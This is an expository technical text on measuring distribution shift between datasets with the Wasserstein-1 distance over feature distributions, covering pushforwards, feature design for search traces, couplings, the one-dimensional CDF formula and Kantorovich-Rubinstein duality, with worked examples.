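# Measuring distribution shift with the Wasserstein-1 distance between feature distributions

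## Distribution shift and how to measure it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. An image classifier may be trained on photographs and then given cartoons. A blood test may be developed on samples from students and then used on elderly patients. A small shift may be harmless where a large one would ruin a system, so it helps to measure the size of the shift. One way is to describe each example by a few measured features and compute how far the features of one dataset would have to move to match those of the other. The Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, defines this quantity exactly.

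### Source, target and risk

The training data come from the source distribution, $\mu_S$, and the data used in testing or encountered in deployment come from the target distribution, $\mu_T$. In practice, we have only finite samples from each.

A loss function assigns a penalty to the model's answer on each example. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model $f$ under a distribution $\mu$ is its expected loss,

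$$R_\mu(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}[\ell(f,z)],$$

and with zero-one loss this is simply the error rate. A classifier that gets 4 in 100 photographs wrong and 30 in 100 cartoons wrong has a source risk of 0.04 and a target risk of 0.30. The same loss works for longer outputs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, apply it to language models that solve puzzles by writing out a search: the loss is 0 if a formal check accepts the output and 1 otherwise.

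For a classifier, each example consists of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. Their joint distribution can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has an everyday example of each kind.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that maps them to labels stays the same. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs might be used on cartoons, which look different but are labeled by the same rule.

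Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, when a disease spreads, more patients have it, but its symptoms don't change.

In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the word a translation system should choose depends on the state.

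Real changes often combine these types of shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes the tunnel under a river when the bridge closes. Both the images and their correct interpretation may change. The types are also easy to confuse. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) presents a benchmark in which one of the artificial shifts replaces each of ten class labels $y$ with $9-y$. This is concept shift, because $p(y \mid x)$ changes. It can look like label shift, but $p(y)$ stays the same because all ten classes are equally frequent.

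Concept shift also limits what any measurement can detect without labels. Suppose that the label "cat" changes to "dog" overnight and the pictures stay the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that nobody could tell from the pictures alone that anything had changed.

### What a measure of shift is for

People want a measure of shift for three rather different jobs, and a measure that suits one may be useless for another.

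The most basic use of the Wasserstein-1 distance is to compare datasets. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that forecast the motion of road users on four kinds of road layout. The distance between the speeds recorded at urban merges and at highway merges is 3.25 metres per second, while the distance between those at intersections and at roundabouts is only 1.36. These distances give some order to the four tasks before anyone trains a model.

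A second use is to warn of failure in deployment, where correct labels often come late or never. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Laboratory results may never arrive, but a monitor can still compare new coughs with those in the training set as they arrive. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would have helped with real patients. Comparing the ages of the healthy samples with those of the intended patients would have exposed the problem early.

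The most ambitious use of a shift measurement is to guarantee that the change in error, $|R_{\mu_T}(f) - R_{\mu_S}(f)|$, stays below some multiple of the measured shift. This guarantee needs assumptions that link the measurement to the model, and much of the theory concerns those assumptions.

### Measures that depend on overlap

Statistics has many measures of the difference between two distributions. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions on a finite set it is

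$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_T \,\|\, \mu_S) = \sum_z \mu_T(z) \log \frac{\mu_T(z)}{\mu_S(z)}.$$

Each term of $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_T \,\|\, \mu_S)$ compares the probability of a case under the target with its probability under the source. If the target contains a case that the source never produces, the denominator of that term is zero and the whole sum is infinite. A target with one novel case in a million therefore gets the same value as a target with only novel cases. $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_S \,\|\, \mu_T)$ can stay finite here, but it becomes infinite if the source contains a case that the target lacks.

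For continuous data, the KL divergence formula needs probability densities, which may not exist. In *Wasserstein GAN*, a paper on training image generators, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) stress that this is common, because realistic data tend to lie on low-dimensional surfaces in a high-dimensional space. Two such surfaces rarely overlap enough for the divergence to be finite. *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (2026) ran into a similar problem when comparing sets of movement paths. The paths filled fewer dimensions than the space they lived in, which made the covariance matrices needed for the KL divergence singular, so the study used Wasserstein distances instead.

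Total variation avoids infinities. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu_S, \mu_T) = \sup_A |\mu_S(A) - \mu_T(A)|.$$

The total variation distance between the source and target distributions limits how much any model's error rate can change from one to the other. Let $A$ be the set of examples that a model gets wrong, so that the probability of $A$ under each distribution is the model's error rate there. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set, so the change in error can never exceed it. This bound requires no assumption about how the model behaves.

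The guarantee is usually uninformative. Total variation reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the two distributions don't overlap, however close together they are, and no error rate can change by more than 1 anyway. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of two distributions that each put all their probability on a single point, where the total variation is 1 unless the points coincide. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their even mixture, is always finite, but it also takes the same value, $\log 2$, whenever the distributions don't overlap.

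A worked example in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) puts one point at 0 and the other at 10. Varying the gap between them gives the following values:

| Gap between the points | KL divergence | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | infinite | 1 | log 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | log 2 | 1 |
| 10 | infinite | 1 | log 2 | 10 |

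Only the last column shows whether two distributions that don't overlap are close together or far apart. Arjovsky and colleagues obtain the same pattern for two parallel line segments in the plane, so it does not depend on the distributions being single points.

Two finite samples of a continuous quantity, recorded finely enough, share no values even when both come from the same distribution, so the total variation between them is 1 even without any shift. The usual remedy is to sort the values into bins and compare the histograms, perhaps with a small constant added to every bin to keep the KL divergence finite. Li and colleagues do this for their speeds, with 100 bins of equal width. The result then depends on the choice of bins. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) explain in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* that a bin-by-bin comparison treats two values in the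 same bin as identical and two values in neighbouring bins as completely different. It therefore misses real differences when the bins are coarse and exaggerates small ones when they are fine.

Overlap-based measures require no notion of distance between examples, and they work well when both distributions cover the same few categories. This is rarely the case with high-dimensional data.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

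The main alternative that also works on features and takes nearness into account is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel $k$, a function that gives a high value to similar examples and a low value to dissimilar ones. With $x, x'$ drawn independently from the source and $y, y'$ from the target,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

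The value is large when examples resemble others from their own dataset more than those from the other dataset. The calculation requires a kernel, but no bins or densities. The usual Gaussian kernel has a width that the user must set. When the gap between two distributions is much greater than that width, the cross term is nearly zero and the value stops growing, so a badly chosen width brings back some of the problems in the table.

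Li and colleagues computed the Wasserstein-1 distance, KL, Jensen–Shannon and MMD on the same speed data. They took the Wasserstein-1 distance as their main measure, partly because it is in metres per second. An MMD value has no such physical unit. But their choice is weak evidence that the Wasserstein-1 distance predicts learning outcomes better than the others, because they chose it by testing 20 distance representations and 15 ways of aggregating them against those same outcomes.

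### Why measure features

The Wasserstein-1 distance depends on a distance between individual examples, and the obvious choices, such as comparing the pixel values of images, are poor. One shift in the benchmark of Ji and colleagues adds 30 to the red value of every pixel in images of 32 by 32 pixels. Ignoring values that hit the top of the scale, this moves each image by $30 \times \sqrt{1024} = 960$ units of Euclidean distance without changing what it depicts. Flipping the labels moves no image at all, yet it makes a previously perfect classifier wrong about every image.

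Features computed from the images alone cannot detect flipped labels, but they can be chosen to ignore the tint. Features that record shape and leave out colour would put the tinted frog almost exactly where the original was. Whether they are the right features depends on the classifier. If it relies on colour, the tint may well cause errors, and a distance computed from those features would not reflect the change that caused them.

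Rubner and colleagues also moved away from comparing pixels. Earlier work had measured how much brightness must move across the image, and how far. They instead compared colours and textures, in spaces where distance corresponds better to what people see. Ordinary red-green-blue coordinates proved inadequate in their experiments, so they used a colour space derived from psychophysical tests.

Text datasets are also hard to compare. If one harmless step is inserted near the start of a long solution, every later token moves, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere. Likelihood, the probability that a model gives to a string, is no better a measure. Zhang and colleagues note that a shallow search that tries all options level by level and a deep search with much backtracking may have similar likelihoods, even though they explore the puzzle in entirely different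 ways. They therefore describe each search by twelve numbers, including its depth and how often it backtracks, and compare datasets using these numbers.

### History of the distance

The mathematics behind the Wasserstein-1 distance dates from 1781, when the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to carry earth from excavations to embankments at the least cost. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a general form of the problem in 1942 and, according to Vershik in *Kantorovich Metric*, connected it with Monge's only in a later note. With his pupil Gennadii Rubinstein, he then recast the least cost in terms of functions with limited slope, the idea behind the later error bounds. *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007) dates Rubinstein's insight to the spring of 1957 and the resulting paper to 1958. According to *Convex optimization* (2021), Roland Dobrushin proposed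 the distance's current name in 1970 after Leonid Vaserstein, who had treated only the case now called Wasserstein-1. "Wasserstein" is the German spelling of his name. Vershik counts a dozen names for the distance, because mathematicians kept rediscovering it. In computer vision, Peleg, Werman and Rom used transport costs to compare grey-scale images in 1989. Rubner and colleagues later used their own version to search 20,000 photographs for similar colours, and called it the earth mover's distance at the suggestion of Jorge Stolfi. It gave the best retrieval of the methods they tried when applied to small clusters of colours, but when applied to coarse histograms it lost to two bin-by-bin measures in a search for pictures of horses.

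### Map, compare, interpret

To measure shift this way, we first apply a fixed function, the feature map $\Phi$, that turns every example in both datasets into a point in feature space. Each dataset then becomes a distribution over that space, called its pushforward distribution. We compare the two distributions by their Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. This distance has the same units as the features, and part of it is sampling noise, which we can estimate by computing the distance between two samples from the same distribution. How the distance relates to the model's error depends on how sharply the model's risk varies across feature space. For example, the distance of 3.25 metres per second between urban and highway merges describes a difference in speeds, and predicting forecasting errors from it requires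 knowing more about the forecaster.

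## From data to features: the pushforward distribution

A feature map $\Phi$ acts on one example at a time, so we need to extend it to distributions before we can use it to measure shift. If an example $z$ is drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$, then $\Phi(z)$ is a random point in feature space. The distribution of $\Phi(z)$ is called the pushforward of $\mu$ by $\Phi$, written $\Phi_\#\mu$.

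### Definition

Take any set $A$ of feature vectors. The features of a random example fall in $A$ exactly when the example belongs to the preimage $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, the set of all $z$ with $\Phi(z) \in A$. The pushforward therefore gives $A$ the probability

$$(\Phi_\#\mu)(A) = \mu(\Phi^{-1}(A)).$$

The notation $\Phi^{-1}$ refers to preimages, which exist for every function, so $\Phi$ does not have to be invertible. It can send many examples to the same point, as a map from long texts to a few numbers usually does.

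When $\mu$ puts all its probability on finitely many examples, the definition becomes a sum:

$$(\Phi_\#\mu)(A) = \sum_{z:\,\Phi(z)\in A} \mu(\{z\}).$$

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the pushforward of a discrete distribution as moving points. Each example keeps its probability when $\Phi$ maps it to feature space, and the probabilities of examples that land on the same point add up. For a dataset of $n$ examples with weight $1/n$ each, computing the pushforward only requires applying $\Phi$ to every example. The pushforward of a continuous distribution is harder to compute. In *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) study how uncertainty about the state of a moving system, such as a car, spreads over time. They note that even when $\mu$ is known, its pushforward by a non-linear function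 generally has no closed form.

Expectations obey a simple change-of-variables rule. For a function $g$ on feature space,

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \Phi_\#\mu}[g(u)] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}[g(\Phi(z))].$$

In the finite case, both sides of this rule are the same sum, with examples that share the same features grouped together on the left and added one by one on the right. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) uses this rule, for continuous $g$, to define the pushforward and gives the preimage formula as an equivalent. Textbooks also have a version for probability densities, with a determinant that corrects for local stretching, but it is of little use here because it needs densities and a smooth, invertible map.

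The rule shows when the features are enough to determine a model's risk. If the loss on an example depends only on its features, so that $\ell(f,z) = g(\Phi(z))$, the risk is the average of $g$ over the pushforward, and two distributions with the same pushforward have the same risk. Real losses usually depend on other things too, and the sufficiency residual $\varepsilon$ in the error bound accounts for that dependence.

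### Measurability

On a set such as the real line, most useful distributions cannot assign a probability to every subset without contradiction. A distribution therefore comes with a σ-algebra, the collection of subsets that have a probability. The probability $(\Phi_\#\mu)(A)$ is defined only if the preimage of $A$ is in the σ-algebra of $\mu$.

A map is measurable if this holds for every Borel set $A$. Borel sets are the sets we can build from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. They include every interval, ball and single point. Continuous maps are measurable, and so are maps that jump at a threshold.

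When the set of possible examples is finite, $\Phi$ is automatically measurable under the usual choice of σ-algebra, the discrete one. It contains every subset, so every preimage under $\Phi$ has a probability. Zhang and colleagues use this argument for their written-out searches. Their models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum length of 1,024 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{4814}$ different texts. This number is finite, so any rule for turning a text into numbers is measurable, however irregular. The same holds for digital images of a fixed size.

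### Four trajectories

Suppose a search can produce only four trajectories, and the only feature is the maximum depth that the search reaches.

| Trajectory | Maximum depth | Source probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| b | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| c | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| d | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The preimage of depth 1 is {a, b}, so depth 1 has probability $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ under the source pushforward and $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$ under the target pushforward. Depths 2 and 4 have one trajectory each. Over depths 1, 2 and 4, the source pushforward is (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the target pushforward is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The mean depth rises from 1.4 to 2.8, and the Wasserstein-1 distance between the pushforwards is 1.4 levels of depth.

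In a different target distribution, trajectory a no longer occurs and its probability has moved to b, so the four probabilities are 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The pushforward is (0.6, 0.4, 0), the same as for the source, so the distance is zero. But a model that solves a and c and always fails on b has an error rate of 0.6 on this target, up from 0.2 on the source.

The two pushforwards are the same distribution, so no method of comparing them can detect this shift. Detecting it requires another feature. For instance, if b visits more nodes than a, adding the number of visited nodes would distinguish a from b.

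### A transport cost on the original examples

The distance between pushforwards also has a description in terms of the original examples. A coupling of $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ is a joint distribution with these two as its marginals. It amounts to a transport plan, which states how much probability goes from each source example $x$ to each target example $y$. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that any plan achieves. With $d$ for the distance on feature space and $\Pi(\mu_S,\mu_T)$ for the set of all couplings,

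$$W_1(\Phi_\#\mu_S, \Phi_\#\mu_T) = \inf_{\gamma \in \Pi(\mu_S,\mu_T)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\big[d(\Phi(x),\Phi(y))\big].$$

So we can transport the examples themselves, as long as we define the distance between $x$ and $y$ as the distance between their features. Figueiredo and colleagues state this identity as a direct consequence of the definitions. The proof has two parts.

For the first half, let $\gamma$ be any plan between the original distributions. Replacing each pair $(x,y)$ by $(\Phi(x),\Phi(y))$ gives a plan between the pushforwards, which has the same average cost by the change-of-variables rule. The left side is therefore no greater than the right.

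For the second half, start with a plan $\pi$ between the pushforwards. Whenever $\pi$ moves probability from one feature point to another, divide that probability among the examples at the two points, in proportion to how common they are. For finite distributions the resulting plan is

$$\gamma(x,y) = \pi(\Phi(x),\Phi(y)) \cdot \frac{\mu_S(x)}{(\Phi_\#\mu_S)(\Phi(x))} \cdot \frac{\mu_T(y)}{(\Phi_\#\mu_T)(\Phi(y))},$$

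with the value 0 wherever a denominator is 0. Summing over $y$ gives back $\mu_S(x)$, and summing over $x$ gives back $\mu_T(y)$, so $\gamma$ is a valid plan. Its cost is that of $\pi$, so the right side is no greater than the left. For continuous distributions, conditional distributions take the place of the fractions.

In the first version of the four-trajectory example, suppose a plan leaves 0.2 of the probability at depth 1. Trajectory a makes up two thirds of the source's probability at that depth and half of the target's. The formula then gives moves of 1/15 from a to a, 1/15 from a to b, 1/30 from b to a and 1/30 from b to b. These add up to 0.2, and all four cover zero distance in feature space, including those between different trajectories.

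Moving probability between examples with the same features does not change the pushforward, so the distance between pushforwards is only a pseudometric on the original distributions. It is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for two distributions that differ. It becomes a true metric if $\Phi$ never sends two examples to the same point, which is rarely possible with a short list of features.

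### How a map stretches distances

Sometimes the original examples already have a distance of their own, $D$. A map $\Phi$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if $d(\Phi(x),\Phi(y)) \le K\,D(x,y)$ for all $x$ and $y$, so that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of $K$. In that case

$$W_1(\Phi_\#\mu_S,\Phi_\#\mu_T) \le K\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T).$$

This inequality follows from the identity above. Under any plan between the original distributions, the average feature distance is at most $K$ times the average original distance, and choosing the plan that minimizes the average original distance gives the result. For example, dropping coordinates from a vector is a map with constant 1, so it cannot increase the Wasserstein-1 distance. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), a paper on the layers that relate tokens in language models, proves the inequality in the same way.

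The inequality works in only one direction, so a small distance between the feature distributions does not imply a small distance between the original distributions. For example, a map that sends every input to the same point makes the feature distance zero for any two original distributions.

Some natural feature maps have no finite Lipschitz constant. Buhai (2026), in *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes*, compares populations in which opportunities, such as job offers, reach some people more often than others. One case uses the logarithm of a person's rate of opportunities as the feature. If all rates are at least $a > 0$, the logarithm has Lipschitz constant $1/a$, but without a positive lower bound it can magnify differences between rates by any factor. Rates of 0.001 and 0.002 differ by 0.001, while their natural logarithms differ by 0.69.

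Taking the logarithm of the rates loses no information, since different rates have different logarithms, but it changes which shifts count as large. If everyone's rate doubles, the distance between the distributions of the logarithms is 0.69 for any population. The distance between the distributions of the rates themselves equals the average rate before the doubling, so it is large where opportunities were already common and small where they were rare.

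Rounding also breaks the Lipschitz condition, though it does much less harm. Rounding to whole numbers sends 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, which stretches a gap of 0.02 by a factor of 50. But Figueiredo and colleagues show that the distance between a distribution and its rounded version is at most the average distance that rounding moves a value. If each value moves to the middle of its bin and the bins have width $h$, that average is at most $h/2$. By the triangle inequality, rounding both datasets changes the distance between them by at most $h$. This bound is a practical advantage over the bin-by-bin measures.

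### Twelve coordinates for a written-out search

Zhang and colleagues' map is an example of a complete hand-designed $\Phi$. Its input is the text of a tree search. Some lines record that the search has generated a node, and others that it has moved to one. Each such line is a node reference. A node's depth is the length of its identifier, so the root has depth 1.

The last column of the table applies the definitions to the beginning of a short trace. The puzzle is to reach 10 from 2, 3 and 5 by arithmetic. The search generates a node for 2 × 5 and moves there. It tries 3 + 10, which fails, and moves to the same node again. It then tries 10 − 3, which also fails, and returns to the root, where the example stops. The four node references have depths 2, 2, 2 and 1.

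| Coordinate | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximum depth | Largest depth of any node reference | 2 |
| 2. Mean depth | Average depth over all node references | 1.75 |
| 3. Spread of depth | Standard deviation of those depths | 0.43 |
| 4. Search volume | Number of node references, with revisits | 4 |
| 5. Deepening rate | Share of steps between successive references that go deeper | 0 |
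| 6. Backtracking rate | Share of those steps that go back up | 1/3 |
| 7. Lateral rate | Share of those steps that stay at the same depth | 2/3 |
| 8. Prune count | Number of times the text reports "No Solution" | 2 |
| 9. Pruning rate | Prune count divided by the number of generated nodes | 2 |
| 10. Solution indicator | 1 if the text reports "Goal Reached", otherwise 0 | 0 |
| 11. Multiplicative count | Number of multiplication and division signs in the text | 4 |
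| 12. Additive count | Number of plus and minus signs in the text | 2 |

Even a short example shows properties that the feature names don't suggest. The pruning rate can exceed 1, because one generated node can lead to several dead ends. The multiplicative count is 4 although the search tried only one multiplication, because the text repeats 2 × 5 each time it prints the current state. This coordinate therefore also reflects how long the search stays below a multiplication.

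Coordinates 5 to 7 add up to 1 whenever the trace has at least two node references, so any two of them determine the third. Including all three still affects the distance. If the lateral rate falls by 0.1 and the backtracking rate rises by 0.1, the point moves by $0.1\sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$, but it would move by 0.1 if the lateral rate were left out.

The twelve coordinates also ignore the numbers in the puzzle. Two searches with the same shape and operation signs have identical features even if their numbers differ, as a and b do in the smaller example. Zhang and colleagues leave the numbers out on purpose, arguing that success in such puzzles depends mostly on whether the search goes deep enough, recovers from dead ends and uses a suitable mix of operations.

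### Requirements on the coordinates

For other kinds of trajectories, someone has to design new coordinates. Zhang and colleagues derive the requirements for these coordinates from each term of their error bound. The bound contains the product of the Wasserstein-1 distance and a Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the model's risk changes across feature space.

Every feature coordinate must be bounded, because otherwise a few extreme trajectories could make the distance arbitrarily large. The bound may grow at most in proportion to the maximum trajectory length. Zhang and colleagues assume that for some models the Lipschitz constant falls in inverse proportion to this length, so the product of the constant and the distance stays bounded as trajectories get longer. The number of node references meets this growth limit, but its square would not.

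The coordinates must come from a reference trajectory, which is the solution that a fixed reference solver produces for the same problem, since the two distributions are supposed to describe the tasks. If the features came from the model's own output, a model that stopped after one step on every problem would produce similar trajectories in the source and the target, and the distance would be near zero however much harder the target problems were. Reference trajectories avoid this, but they make the distance depend on the solver, because solving the same problems by another method changes the features.

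A one-unit step along a coordinate must mean the same everywhere, because the Lipschitz constant is a ratio of change in risk to distance in feature space. Categories therefore enter as separate counts rather than as numbers on a single coordinate. If plus, minus, times and divide were numbered 1 to 4, replacing plus with divide would arbitrarily count as three times as large a change as replacing plus with minus. If the coordinates are weighted, the weights must be the same for every pair of datasets.

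Different coordinates may still have very different ranges. The deepening, backtracking and lateral rates never exceed 1, but the search volume can be orders of magnitude larger and would dominate a plain Euclidean distance. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale every coordinate before they estimate the distance. Because a rate measures a share of steps, the same change in a rate can represent different numbers of steps. A rise of 0.1 in the backtracking rate is one step in a trace with ten steps and a hundred in a trace with a thousand.

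The feature map should also have few coordinates, because the number of samples needed to estimate the Wasserstein-1 distance grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Even a coordinate that carries some information increases the number needed. This is one reason to describe only the kinds of steps and their order, and to leave content such as the names of objects to the residual $\varepsilon$.

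The first of two more specialised requirements concerns padding. If a step that changes nothing, such as $x = x$, is inserted using $k$ tokens, every coordinate must change by a limited amount that does not depend on $k$, and one coordinate must count the inserted step. The search volume does this, since it rises by exactly 1. The length of the text in tokens would instead rise by $k$. Zhang and colleagues compare models that represent token positions in different ways by dividing a jump in risk by the distance that the insertion moves the features, and if token length were a feature, this ratio would approach zero as $k$ grows.

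The features must also include a coordinate for how deeply steps are nested, because part of the bound implies that models with too few layers fail on deep nesting. In the puzzle, this coordinate is maximum depth.

These requirements all come from one particular bound, so not all of them matter for every use. Someone who only wants to compare two datasets can drop the last two, and Zhang and colleagues include token length in some larger feature sets when they are not comparing models. Boundedness and fixed units are harder to drop, because the distance is difficult to interpret without them.

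### Learned feature maps

Instead of designing $\Phi$ by hand, we can take it from a neural network, usually by using the list of numbers that one of its inner layers computes for each example. This requires no parser or theory of which features matter, and it can capture content that the twelve hand-designed coordinates leave out, such as the numbers in a puzzle. But the learned coordinates have no units or names, so we can't interpret a distance of 1.4 between them as an amount of any known quantity.

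If the network is still training, $\Phi$ changes with every update, so the distance between two fixed datasets can change too. Tracking a shift over time therefore requires computing all features with the same saved copy of the network.

Even a finished network has an arbitrary scale. By the transport-cost identity, multiplying all features by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the cost of every plan by $c$, and therefore also the distance:

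$$W_1((c\Phi)_\#\mu_S,(c\Phi)_\#\mu_T) = c\,W_1(\Phi_\#\mu_S,\Phi_\#\mu_T).$$

Multiplying the outputs of one layer by 10 and dividing the weights applied to them by 10 leaves the network's answers unchanged but makes the distance at that layer ten times as large. An error bound that multiplies this distance by the Lipschitz constant of the risk stays the same, because the constant falls by the same factor. But the distance alone cannot show that the shift is larger for one network than for another.

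Dividing the distance by a within-group baseline (the distance between two samples of the same distribution) removes a common scale factor but not unequal stretching, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose one shift moves every example by 1 along the first coordinate and another moves every example by 2 along the second, so the second shift is larger. If a retrained network computes the same two features but triples the first, the distances become 3 and 2, and the first shift becomes larger. Standardising each coordinate separately would correct this case, but not one in which the new network also mixes the coordinates.

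Some methods also train $\Phi$ to minimize the distance between the source and target pushforwards, in the hope that a model will then work equally well on both. But a map that sends every example to the same point makes this distance zero, and a model using its features cannot tell a cat from a dog.

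## The Wasserstein-1 distance and when it is well defined

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. For some distributions this average is infinite, so the definition needs a condition that guarantees a finite value. Let $\nu_S = \Phi_\#\mu_S$ and $\nu_T = \Phi_\#\mu_T$ be the source and target pushforwards, and let $d(u,v)$ be the distance between points $u$ and $v$ in feature space.

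### Couplings and their cost

For finite distributions, we can write a coupling $\pi$ of $\nu_S$ and $\nu_T$ as a table whose entry $\pi(u,v)$ is the probability that travels from $u$ to $v$. No entry is negative, all the probability at $u$ must go somewhere, and $v$ must receive exactly what the target requires:

$$\sum_v \pi(u,v) = \nu_S(u), \qquad \sum_u \pi(u,v) = \nu_T(v).$$

At least one coupling always exists, because we can draw $u$ and $v$ independently. The cost of a coupling is the average distance between $u$ and $v$, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is

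$$W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(\nu_S,\nu_T)} \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}[d(u,v)].$$

The infimum is the greatest lower bound on the expected distance over all couplings. The definition uses an infimum rather than a minimum because proving that some coupling attains it requires a separate argument.

In the four-trajectory example, the only feature was the maximum depth of a search, and the pushforwards over depths 1, 2 and 4 were (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Here are three of the possible plans:

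| Move | Distance | Independent draws | Matched in order | Least probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Cost** | | **1.56** | **1.4** | **1.4** |

The in-order plan moves the shallowest part of the source to the shallowest part of the target and continues in order of increasing depth. Its cost is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$.

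No plan can cost less than 1.4, because every plan must raise the mean depth from 1.4 to 2.8, and moving probability one level deeper adds the same amount to the mean as to the cost. A plan that only moves probability deeper or leaves it in place therefore costs exactly 1.4. Moving probability to a shallower depth adds to the cost twice, once for the move itself and once for the extra deeper moves needed to offset it. The independent plan moves 0.08 of the probability one level shallower, so it costs $1.4 + 2 \times 0.08 = 1.56$.

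Many plans may achieve the Wasserstein-1 distance. The last two plans in the table both do, and so does every mixture of them. An optimal plan is therefore not a record of how individual source trajectories turned into target trajectories.

### Distributions of a single feature

With a single numerical feature, we can find the distance without searching for a plan. Let $F_S(t)$ and $F_T(t)$ be the cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a value of at most $t$. Then

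$$W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F_S(t) - F_T(t)|\,dt,$$

which is the area between the two curves. For distributions with finitely many values, the area is a sum of rectangles, as *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) explains. Between depths 1 and 2, the source function is 0.6 and the target function is 0.2. Between depths 2 and 4 they are 1 and 0.5. The area is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.4$, in agreement with the plan.

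The formula follows from counting the probability that must cross each depth $t$. The source has probability $F_S(t)$ on the shallow side of $t$ and the target has $F_T(t)$, so every plan must move at least $|F_S(t) - F_T(t)|$ across $t$. Integrating this difference over all $t$ gives a lower bound on the average distance that any plan moves probability. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) makes this rigorous by writing $|u-v|$ as the length of the set of $t$ between $u$ and $v$. The plan that matches the source and target in order achieves the bound because it never moves probability across the same $t$ in both directions.

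Points with several features have no natural order, so the formula doesn't apply. Adding up a separate distance for each feature doesn't work either, because the sum misses changes in how the features occur together. Suppose half the source examples have features (0, 0) and half have (1, 1), while the target examples are split evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both datasets, so both one-feature distances are zero. But every source point is at distance 1 from every target point, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between the joint distributions is 1.

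### The dual formula

The same distance has a second description, which doesn't mention transport. Call a function $g$ on feature space 1-Lipschitz if $|g(u)-g(v)| \le d(u,v)$ for all $u$ and $v$. We can think of $g$ as a score that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality states that

$$W_1(\nu_S,\nu_T) = \sup_{g\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{v\sim\nu_T}[g(v)] - \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\nu_S}[g(u)] \Big).$$

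So the Wasserstein-1 distance is the largest difference in mean score that any such function can produce between the two distributions.

Half of this is easy to prove. For any coupling $\pi$ and any 1-Lipschitz $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu_T}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu_S}[g] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(v)-g(u)] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[d(u,v)].$$

The difference between the two distributions in the mean of any 1-Lipschitz score therefore cannot exceed the average distance that any transport plan moves the mass. It is harder to prove that the largest such difference equals the smallest average distance.

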